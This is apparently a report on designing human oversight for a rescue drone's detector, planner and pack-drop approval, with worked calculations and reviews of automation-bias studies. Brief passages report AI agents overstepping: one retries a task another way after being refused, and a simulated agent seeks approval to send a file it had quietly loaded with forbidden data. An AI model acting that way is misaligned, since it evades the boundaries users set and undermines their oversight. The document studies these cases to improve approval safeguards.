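The higher a drone flies, the fewer pixels a person fills in its images. In *Human Detection in UAV Thermal Imagery*, Ulmămei, D'Adamo and colleagues (2025) combined more than 75,000 thermal images, including new ones from the mountains. Their detectors scored about 85% on the equivalent of mAP50 overall, but only about 28% on the people who appeared smallest. In the rescue images that Büttner and colleagues collected, the average person was about ten pixels tall, so the lower figure may be the better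 guide to a real search.

The Croatian trial shows how much detection can fall when several conditions change at once. The detector was trained on images from an earlier trial on the same mountain, where it found 95% of people when each pixel covered 2 to 2.5 centimetres of ground. In the main trial, under cloud and fog, it found 68%, 37% and 38% at that resolution in three search missions, although the last had only seven labelled people. The cameras and backgrounds also differed, so the weather may not be the main cause. Dumenčić and colleagues had used the earlier figures to calculate how thoroughly the drones were searching each area. A commander who relied on such a calculation could rule out ground that still needed searching.

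Detection also depends on the missing person's clothes and posture. On Venkat and Anjali's own flights, a person in red walking over bright gravel was among the detector's top 16 candidates in up to 92% of images from 117 metres. A person keeping still in earth-coloured clothes was among them in at most 7.5% of images from 60 metres or higher. The flights covered one site with one or two people, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of clothing, posture and tree cover. But Manzini and Murphy note that missing people are often covered in mud and tend to seek shelter, while the people in datasets often wear clean, bright clothes and stand in the open. The rescue service should ask its volunteers to lie still in dull jackets, some of them under trees.

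Three kinds of ground, day and night, three kinds of weather and three flying heights already make 54 combinations. The service won't test them all, and the grant of authority should exclude those it hasn't tested.

### Checking the confidence scores

Scores can help the payload operator decide which mark to check first. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 80% of the detections scored 80% are people.

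To check this, the service groups detections from its test flights by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its detections that were correct. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes this method and mentions earlier work that also grouped detections by size and position in the image. Grouping by size would show whether the scores are less trustworthy for small, distant people.

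Suppose 200 detections have an average score of 80%, but only 120 of them, or 60%, are people. The detector is overconfident by 20 percentage points in that group. Another 800 detections average 10%, and 40 of them, or 5%, are people, a gap of 5 points. The usual summary, detection expected calibration error, weights each gap by the group's share of all detections:

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

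The many low-scoring detections lower the result, a drawback that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also notes. If the alarm threshold is 50%, the crew never sees those detections, so the 20-point gap is the relevant one.

Neural networks are often overconfident, according to research cited in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen using labelled data, before turning them into probabilities.

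The test footage also needs a realistic share of empty ground. If half the test tiles contain a person, and a score of 80% is right 80% of the time, a tile with a person is four times as likely to get that score as an empty one. On a mountainside where one tile in 10,000 contains a person, the odds that a tile with that score contains one are 4 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.04%.

### The people nobody sees

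The detector gives no score to a person it misses, so calibrating the scores doesn't reveal misses. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that ordinary detectors also don't estimate the probability that an area is empty. The screen looks the same whether a slope is empty or the software has failed to mark a climber on it.

The perception stage therefore carries risk even though the software makes no decisions. If the payload operator checks only the marks, the detector's output determines which parts of the mountain a person examines. The commander may then send the rescuers to another valley even though no one has made a visible mistake. In the Wu-Murad search, each version of the detector left more than 17,000 images unmarked, and the people checking its marks had no reason to open them.

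Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that the boxes the detector still drew in bad conditions mostly stayed on the person. The main failure was a missing box, which an operator can't notice in the way they might notice a misplaced one. They conclude that this defeats human oversight, which is true if oversight consists only of checking the boxes, but the service can also monitor the conditions. The pair suggest measuring light levels from the aircraft and not using the detector as the main search method where it finds almost nobody. In *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general version, in which software would tag the weather, light and terrain, compare them with the training data, and bring people back into the decision when the match was poor. They had not yet built the full system. On the rescue drone,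 a poor match should trigger a warning to search by eye, and the search map should not show that ground as covered.

Checking unmarked tiles at random is a poor way to find people the software missed. If it has missed the one person in 10,000 tiles, a reviewer who opens 500 of the unmarked tiles has only about a 5% chance of finding them. Training flights over volunteers hidden on the ground, in places the crew doesn't know, would reveal far more.

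### Privacy

A service that tries to miss nobody has reason to film more ground and keep more footage, and most of the people it records won't be the ones it is looking for. Police and other public safety agencies face this problem on a larger scale. ASIS International (2026), a security industry body, reports that they are increasingly adopting drone-as-first-responder programmes, which send a drone to an incident ahead of the responders. The drone can film gardens, windows and passers-by on the way. Before the 2026 football World Cup, Autonomy Global's *Public Safety UAS in 2026* (2026) described plans for overhead views of stadium perimeters, transport hubs and fan zones, so that command centres could spot anomalies early.

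Because targets are rare, even a small error rate makes such monitoring more intrusive. Software that wrongly marked 0.5% of a crowd of 60,000 as suspicious would pick out 300 innocent people. A false alarm on a mountain wastes a few seconds, but one in a crowd could lead a police officer to stop an innocent person.

Thermal images reveal less than colour ones. A law firm advised Büttner and colleagues that nobody could distinguish individuals in their data by body contours or heat signatures. That advice is less reassuring for a rescue flight, where the recording has a time and location and may show someone leaving a particular house.

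Deleting all unmarked footage right after a flight would protect bystanders but destroy the evidence of people the software had missed. The service can reduce this conflict by testing mostly with volunteers who have agreed to long storage, and by deleting mission footage on a fixed date once a reviewer has checked it. The grant of authority for detection should also state what the software may look for, where it may look, and who may see the recordings, so that using the rescue detector to look for trespassers would require a new grant.

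## Stage two, advice

In the decision-support stage, the rescue service's planner uses the detector's marks, the terrain, the weather and the missing person's last known position to propose where to search next.

A recommendation is harder to check than a detector's mark. The payload operator can look at a warm shape that the detector has marked, but nothing on the screen settles whether the north gully is the right place to search when the planner proposes it. The proposal mixes facts with guesses about how lost people behave. To judge it properly, the commander has to work out what else the drone could do with the same battery, which is the work the planner is supposed to save.

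A commander in a hurry can approve a plausible plan without considering an alternative. If the plan is wrong, the drone will search the wrong valley, and the record will show that a person approved it.

### Measuring the commander and the planner together

Once the planner gives advice, how well searches go depends on both the planner's accuracy and which proposals the commander accepts. The service therefore also needs to measure how often the commander accepts correct advice and how often the commander rejects wrong advice.

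Suppose the planner makes 1,000 proposals, and in 900 of them the missing person really is in the proposed area. The commander accepts 98% of the right proposals and 80% of the wrong ones:

| | Commander accepts | Commander rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right proposals | 882 | 18 |
| 100 wrong proposals | 80 | 20 |

If every rejection reverses the outcome, the commander corrects 20 bad searches and ruins 18 good ones. The commander and planner together are then right 882 + 20 = 902 times in 1,000, or 90.2%, compared with 90% for the planner alone. With 200 flights a year and one proposal per flight, the commander's review would add a net one good search every two and a half years.

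More generally, let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the commander accepts, and *r* the share of wrong advice that the commander rejects. The pair is right with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*,

which is higher than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *p*(1 − *a*). When *p* is 90%, right proposals are nine times as common as wrong ones, so the commander has to reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate of right advice. A commander who rejects 2% of right proposals must catch more than 18% of the wrong ones to do any good, and one who rejects 5% must catch more than 45%. Anyone who rejects more than about 11% of right proposals makes the results worse, even by catching every error.

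| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Pair is right, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20% | 90.2 |
| 98% | 50% | 93.2 |
| 98% | 80% | 96.2 |
| 95% | 50% | 90.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 89.0 |

A commander who accepts 98% of right advice would have to reject 68% of wrong advice to cut the planner's errors from 10 in 100 to 5.

The calculation overstates the commander's contribution, because a commander who rightly rejects one valley may still choose another wrong one. If the commander finds the right area after only half of the 20 justified rejections, the commander and planner together are right 892 times in 1,000, which is worse than the planner alone.

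The advice may still be well worth having. If commanders planning alone choose the right area 70 times in 100, the planner has raised that to about 90. But nearly all of the improvement comes from following the planner, and the service shouldn't count the commander's review as a strong safeguard against the planner's mistakes.

These rates are hard to measure on real missions. The service often won't learn whether a rejected proposal was right, and 200 flights would produce only about 20 wrong proposals. If the commander accepted 16 of those 20, the true acceptance rate for wrong proposals could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A better method is to replay past searches with known outcomes and plant wrong proposals among the right ones.

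The planted errors should be rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A commander who sees a bad proposal every few minutes in an exercise will probably be warier than the same commander after a month of good ones.

### Why people follow wrong advice

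Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a payload operator misses a climber the system did not mark. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. Omission errors can already occur at the perception stage, and advice adds the risk of commission errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system, which they present as a weakness of keeping a human in the loop.

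*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system using software that diagnosed faults. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it. Most of those participants had not checked the readings that would have exposed the mistake. People who had never seen the software fail during training were more likely to skip the checks.

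Some participants in the 2012 experiments checked the readings that contradicted the software and still made mistakes, because they either discounted the readings or looked at them without taking them in. The rescue service could require the commander to open the terrain map before accepting a proposal, but the commander could still miss the cliff on it.

Some evidence suggests that recommendations mislead people more than information does. Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids with pilots, in an experiment that Manzey and colleagues summarise. One aid reported whether ice was forming on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended a response. Pilots often followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

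Manzey and colleagues didn't find the same difference among 56 engineering students who used the life-support simulation. One group's software only diagnosed the fault, the second group's also listed the right actions, and the third group's carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. All three groups showed a similar degree of automation bias. The bias may therefore begin as soon as people rely on a machine's assessment of the situation, before it recommends any action.

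*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After answering, most received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

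People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI system, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to rely on it but too little to see its limits. That is plausible, but changing an answer is sometimes right, and these rates don't show who yields to bad advice in particular, which the service needs to know.

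Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, wrong AI advice made the cadets switch to a wrong answer about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the public group. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience with it.

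The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets were volunteers from a single academy. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to use because, judging by the number of trials, it counts people as rejecting the advice when their first answer already agreed with it and they kept that answer.

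The rescue service can't use these percentages in its own calculation, because a commander who has several minutes and knows the planner well is in a different position from a stranger with ten seconds and a picture of an aircraft. The service can still learn from them that people sometimes abandon a correct judgement even when they can see the evidence for it, and that groups differ a good deal in how often they do so.

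### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The planner can also stop altogether, leaving the commander to plan the rest of the search alone. Some researchers expect such failures to do more harm the more work the system normally does. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier experiments) that supports the idea. "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

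The meta-analysis covers 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and then ranked the results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if results always improve with more automation, −1 if they always get worse, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern. Finally, they averaged the taus of all the experiments that had measured the same thing:

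| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p-value, one-tailed | Direction with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 | 12 better, 3 no change, 1 worse |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 5 worse, 4 no worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 5 worse, 4 no change, 2 better |

People also tended to report a lower workload with more automation, but the results varied widely and the average was not significant.

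The benefit in routine work is well supported. The evidence of harm is much weaker, since the result for manual performance rests on nine experiments, only five of which point to harm. The statistical test was also lenient, because it covered only effects in the predicted direction and used thresholds that correspond to a 10% significance level. With a more usual two-tailed test at 5%, neither the effect on manual performance (p about 0.06) nor the effect on situation awareness (p about 0.10) would be significant. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

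Harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, the step from perception to decision support. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. The researchers argue that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which makes it easier for them to take over.

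Only two of the six experiments contributed to the tau of −0.90, both run by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, so it is a weaker warning against letting software give advice than it looks. In their experiment with the engineering students, only the group whose software also carried out the actions had trouble returning to manual work. That puts the harm at human-authorised action, one stage later than the boundary suggests, and leaves little evidence that advice alone makes a breakdown worse.

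Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted that experimental data could predict performance in complex systems. They then tested the lumberjack effect on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator of a power plant used a system that helped them follow operating procedures. Each crew used it at four settings, from fully manual to highly automated. In every scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close another valve while dealing with further faults. More automation improved situation awareness and made no measurable difference to workload or to how well crews handled the failure.

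Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test, because the valve failed and the procedure system did not. Software built to help people manage faults might be expected to do so as long as it keeps working. They also object to the measure of situation awareness, which was based on asking operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, and the study didn't measure performance when everything worked. The operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

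A later critic, a specialist in situation awareness, argued that a stuck valve is a fair test, because in real accidents the software often works as designed but meets a situation it can't handle. But this critic accepted the other four objections and pointed to a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. In more than half of them, the crew had lost track of what was happening.

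Jamieson and Skraaning answered the complaint about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios. They still found no effect on response time or performance, although the larger analysis had a good chance of detecting one. They also rejected a suggestion that their crews had only one thing to do, because problems accumulated throughout each scenario.

The accident list is good evidence that experienced crews can lose track of automated systems outside the laboratory. It can't show that more automation makes failures worse, because it leaves out the failures that crews with less automation would have had and the accidents that automation prevented. The nuclear experiment is good evidence against treating the lumberjack effect as a universal law. But it has little bearing on cases where a planner proposes the wrong valley with high confidence, which is the failure that should worry the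 rescue service most.

There is strong evidence that automation helps while it works, and weaker evidence that it can leave people less able to cope when it fails. Wickens and colleagues say that whether the effect applies to complex real work "remains an open issue". In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested experts on a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and reported that the results confirmed some of the laboratory findings. The early experiments therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because they used students.

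The service can test its crews for both kinds of failure. In one exercise, the instructor switches the planner off halfway through a search and measures how long the commander takes to produce a sound plan. In another, the instructor gives the planner a false last known position, so that its proposals look reasonable but are wrong, and records whether the commander notices.

### When the marks and the advice fail together

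The planner uses the detector's marks, so a detector mistake can mislead the commander twice. An experiment published in 2025 tested a similar arrangement with 192 people in simulated air traffic control. One kind of automation highlighted pairs of aircraft on course to collide or pass too close, and left people to resolve the conflicts. Another resolved the conflicts itself. Some participants had one kind and some had both, and the automation failed once.

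When people had both the highlighting and the resolving software and only the resolving software failed, they noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the resolving software alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower, because the highlighting still drew their attention to the conflict. When both failed together, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with the resolving software alone. It was 42 points higher for people who had only the highlighting when it failed. They had apparently come to rely on the highlights to know where to look.

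The resolving software went beyond advice and acted by itself, but unreliable highlighting poses the same danger for the rescue drone. If the detector marks a climber in the east valley and the planner still proposes the west, the commander has a reason to object. If the detector misses the climber over warm rock, the planner steers the search away from the east valley and the screen shows nothing there to contradict it. The service should therefore include detector misses among its planted errors.

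### Whether the pair beats either one alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis comparing people working with AI to people alone and AI alone across many tasks. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

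The losses came in decision tasks, while combinations of people and AI did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations also gained when people alone were better than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. The rescue planner is better than the commander and its task is a decision, so the service should expect little from the commander's review.

This comparison is demanding because a pair can greatly outperform the person alone and still count as a loss. The result may also be out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

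*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, covers a more recent and almost entirely different set of studies and found a similar pattern. AI improved people's performance, but people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause, but there is good reason to think it helps.

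Suppose each search has one right area. Without advice, the commander picks it in 70 searches out of 100. The planner picks it in 90, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 63 searches, only the planner in 27, only the commander in 7, and neither in 3. A commander who always knew whose choice was better would be right in 97. But when only one of them is right, it is the planner in 27 cases out of 34, so a commander who overrules the planner on a general feeling will usually replace a right choice with a wrong one.

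The commander has good reason to overrule the planner after learning something that isn't in the planner's data. If the missing man's sister phones to say that he had changed his mind about the route, the planner's proposal rests on a false assumption, however accurate its past proposals have been. The service could have the planner calculate from terrain, weather and past searches, then recalculate after the commander adds what witnesses have said.

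### Ways of presenting advice

The service can design the planner's screen to show alternatives, show the planner's uncertainty, or ask for the commander's judgement first. None of the experiments above compared these three designs with one another, so the evidence for each is partly indirect.

A planner that shows alternatives gives the commander something to compare. In an experiment on military command decisions, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, Rovira and colleagues tested one aid that gave information and three that gave increasing support for the decision. When the advice was wrong, decisions suffered most with the aid that recommended a single best option. A planner that offered the north gully, the east ridge and the lake shore might therefore do less damage when wrong than one that offered only the gully.

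Alternatives help less if they all depend on the same mistake. If the planner has the wrong starting point, all three areas may be in the wrong valley, and the commander gets a false impression of having considered the options. At least one alternative should rest on a different assumption, for example that the hiker turned back.

Showing uncertainty helps the commander see when a proposal is a close call. If the planner gives the gully a 45% chance and the ridge 40%, a little local knowledge could reasonably change the choice. If it gives the gully 85%, the commander needs a much better reason to search elsewhere. This works only if the percentages are calibrated, so the service should compare them with where people turned up on past searches, as it does with the detector's scores.

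Even then, people may ignore the information. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The comparable members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response looks sensible, but it couldn't improve their accuracy in this experiment because the researchers had decided at random which advice was right. In its exercises, the rescue service should check whether commanders reject more wrong proposals when the planner is unsure, not just more proposals overall.

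Asking the commander to mark an area on the map before the planner's proposal appears makes it harder to approve a plan without thinking. Both aircraft experiments also asked for people's judgement first, and some people still gave up correct answers, so this order doesn't prevent automation bias. The experiments can't show whether it reduces the bias, because nobody in them saw the advice first.

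The order also means that every search adds to a record of what the commander would have done alone. The service can then compare the commander, the planner and the two together on the same searches. Commanders also get regular practice in planning, which they could otherwise lose. The drawbacks are the extra time and the risk that a commander who has committed to an area will defend that choice. There is time for a minute's thought before take-off, but there may not be when the drone has ten minutes of battery left.

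Whichever design the service chooses, it also has to decide how the planner should explain its advice. The studies in *AutoAnalysis* in which the AI gave an explanation showed a larger improvement over people working alone. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, and the best designs encouraged people to verify the advice independently. Both findings could be true, because an explanation may improve results by persuading people to accept more correct advice without helping them reject more wrong advice.

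A useful explanation from the rescue planner would point to something the commander can check. If the planner reports a "warm shape beside the stream at 14:10" and attaches the image, the commander can see that the shape is a sheep. An explanation such as "high probability based on terrain" gives the commander nothing to check.

A reasonable design would combine these methods. Before take-off, the commander chooses an area, and the planner then shows two or three alternatives, each with a calibrated probability and a reason the commander can check. During the flight, when time is short, the planner shows the alternatives without waiting for the commander to choose first.

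A single small service probably wouldn't have enough data to compare this design with a simpler one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 60% in the acceptance rate for wrong advice, it would need about 80 wrong proposals with each display. If one proposal in ten is wrong, that means replaying about 800 proposals with each display. Several rescue services could share the work by using the same set of past searches.

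Training is cheaper and can start at once. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, seeing the software fail affected people more than seeing it work well. Before commanders use the planner on a mission, the service should therefore have them work through searches in which the planner was wrong, including some in which its proposal looked convincing.

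## Stage three, action after a person approves

The rescue service uses human-authorised action, the third stage, only for dropping the pack.

Suppose a climber has broken a leg on a snow slope at dusk, and a companion is sitting nearby. The payload operator has confirmed that both warm shapes are people, and the drone is hovering 20 metres above the snow. The drop then takes seven steps:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | How it shows |
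|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The planner proposes one drop point | After a refusal, it proposes almost the same point again | The log contains a string of similar requests |
| Evidence | The screen shows the predicted landing area, the people near it and the wind | The video has frozen | The time stamp stops advancing |
| Limit check | Separate software compares the proposal with the limits in the grant | The wind sensor has failed and reads zero | The drone leans into a wind that the sensor doesn't register |
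| Decision | The commander approves, refuses or asks for another point | The commander approves without looking | Approvals come within a second or two, even for faulty requests |
| Execution | The limit check runs again and the drone releases the pack | The drone has drifted from the approved point | The approved and actual positions differ |
| Confirmation | A sensor on the hook and the camera show whether the pack has gone and where it landed | The pack jams, but the screen reports a release | The motors still draw as much power as before |
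| Log | The system stores the request, the pictures, the decision and the result | It stores only the decision | A reviewer can't tell what the commander saw |

The limit check runs before the decision so that the commander doesn't spend time on a drop that the grant forbids. It runs again just before release because the wind may have risen.

The approval also has to apply only to the drop that the commander reviewed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval system for AI agents that handle files and email. The system ties each approval to the exact action the person reviewed and checks again if the details change. On the drone, an approval would cover one pack and one drop point, so if the planner later moved the point by five metres, it would need a new approval.

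A refusal needs a clear scope too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent tried another way to do the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary they had tried to set. After a refusal, the drop planner should wait until the commander asks for another point or something on the slope changes.

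### What the commander sees

Hossain and colleagues also tested how the evidence on the screen affects approvals. They asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requests each from a simulated AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless, but it has earlier copied raw invoices into that file. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

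| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the third, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so a commander might do better.

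A drop point can have the same kind of problem. It may look clear on the map because the planner relied on a detection that the payload operator had marked as doubtful an hour earlier. The screen should show that doubt next to the approve button.

Some of the evidence for a decision comes from outside the drone. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes work with emergency responders on drones for river rescue. The drone compares how soon a rescue boat and a flotation device could reach the victim. People can correct the boat's arrival time, and can see from the video whether the victim is conscious, under branches or already safe on a rock. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), about the same system, adds that a device dropped just as the boat arrives could hinder the rescue. The mountain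 commander should likewise know where the ground team is before approving a drop.

Interviews with working pilots show how much a crew depends on its screens. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), a study led from the University of Southampton, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of whom served in the Royal Air Force and four of whom flew for companies. Each described a time they had intervened in highly automated flight and a time the system had intervened or called for the crew to do so. The pilots had intervened to avoid bad weather or other aircraft, correct an input error, or deal with a fault the system hadn't yet reported. Most of the system's interventions followed sensor failures.

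The pilots talked about display indications more than anything else, because the screen was often their only source of information about the aircraft. They could easily overlook old or incorrect sensor data. Some displays showed only current values, so pilots had to remember earlier readings to spot a slow failure. They also lacked physical cues such as engine noise, which had helped those who had worked close to the aircraft as safety pilots. When something failed, pilots commonly felt they had to rely on the automation because they couldn't fly the aircraft manually. One pilot, recalling an incident, said they wouldn't have trusted the aircraft "because I don't know what it's doing".

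The study is small, and nobody in it was approving an action that software had prepared. More than half of the interviews were with crews of the Reaper, a large military drone, and the researchers asked only about events that hadn't ended badly. But the finding about old data applies directly to the pack, because a frozen picture of an empty landing area looks the same as a live one. Grindley and colleagues recommend that systems detect stale data and report it to the operator. The rescue service could go further and disable the approve button whenever the picture is more than two seconds old.

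### When an approval is a decision

Roff and Moyes argue that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clarity or awareness, isn't exercising substantive human control. Their paper develops the idea of meaningful human control, which governments and campaigners use in debates about autonomous weapons.

Others have tried to state what human control requires besides an approval button. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for arms control on robots, calls for full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to changes since the attack was planned, active mental participation, and enough time to deliberate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for oversight of any AI system. The person needs the power to affect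 the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly.

To meet these conditions, the rescue commander needs relevant information, enough time, a real alternative, competence, and authority to refuse without penalty. The volunteers with the two fuller screens took a median of 33 to 39 seconds, so a planner's request for approval comes too late if the drone has only 15 seconds of hovering time left.

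A second button does not by itself give the person approving an action a real alternative. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. A simulated AI system offered them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and they could also reject every action. Those offered only one decided faster and more accurately, because the system had removed the wrong answers, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so couldn't resolve the situation. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice.

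Refusing a drop is a better option than that, because the drone safely keeps the pack. But at dusk, with the climber getting colder, the commander may feel unable to refuse. The commander should therefore also be able to ask for another drop point or have the payload operator release the pack by hand. Sharkey (2018) similarly ranks levels of human control over weapons, placing approval of a single target selected by a program below choosing from a list.

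The commander becomes competent partly by practising with bad proposals. He or she needs to know how far a pack drifts in the wind and which people the detector tends to miss. Without that knowledge, more time and a better screen won't help much.

Authority to refuse a drop is hard to secure because commanders risk more blame for refusing wrongly than for approving wrongly. If a wrong refusal leaves a casualty without a blanket, everyone will know who made the decision, but a commander who approves a bad drop can blame the planner. The service should therefore promise in writing not to penalise refusals made in good faith, and examine bad approvals as closely as bad refusals.

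Some writers doubt that these conditions are enough, or that anyone can meet them. An article on the International Committee of the Red Cross blog (ICRC, 2018) gives three reasons for doubt about autonomous weapons: people's cognitive limits when working with machines, the basis on which algorithms decide, and the speed at which they act. Speed matters less for a hovering drone, which can wait, but the other two reasons still apply.

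An article in Just Security argues that control is a series of human judgments made over a system's whole life, not one act by one person. This is largely true of the rescue drone, because the commander's approval depends on the wind limit that the head of operations accepted, the payload operator's reading of the images, and the training flights that informed both.

Philosophers have reached a similar view by setting two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires a system to capture the relevant human moral reasons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). A planner that does not account for an arriving ground team fails this condition even if the commander approves the drop. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the design or operation of the system to understand what it can do and be suitably placed to take moral responsibility, according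 to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). In the rescue service, that person may be the head of operations rather than the commander.

### How much one approval covers

An approval can cover one action, a batch of actions, or every action of a certain kind for a period:

| Scope | Example | What the commander has checked |
|---|---|---|
| One action | This pack, at this point, within 30 seconds | The scene as it is |
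| A batch | Five packs for five avalanche survivors | Five scenes as they were at the start |
| A class for a period | A pack for anyone found on this snowfield before 16:00 | Only the rule |

Approving five drops as a batch requires fewer requests than approving each one separately, but the evidence is older by the time of the later drops. If each drop takes three minutes, the fifth comes 12 minutes after the first. The chance of an error also grows with the number of drops. If each point has a 2% chance of being unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is unsafe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The commander could approve the batch as a plan and still confirm each drop just before it happens.

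When a person approves a class of drops, nobody approves each particular drop, so the human is no longer in the loop for it. Approving a class is a small grant of authority and needs the same evidence as any other grant.

Standing permissions are tempting because people tire of repeated requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found that users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. People also get used to requests and stop scrutinising them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

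An experiment on repeated requests suggests that standing rules don't solve this problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second saw only the ten that an AI model referred to them, including all seven excessive ones. The third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

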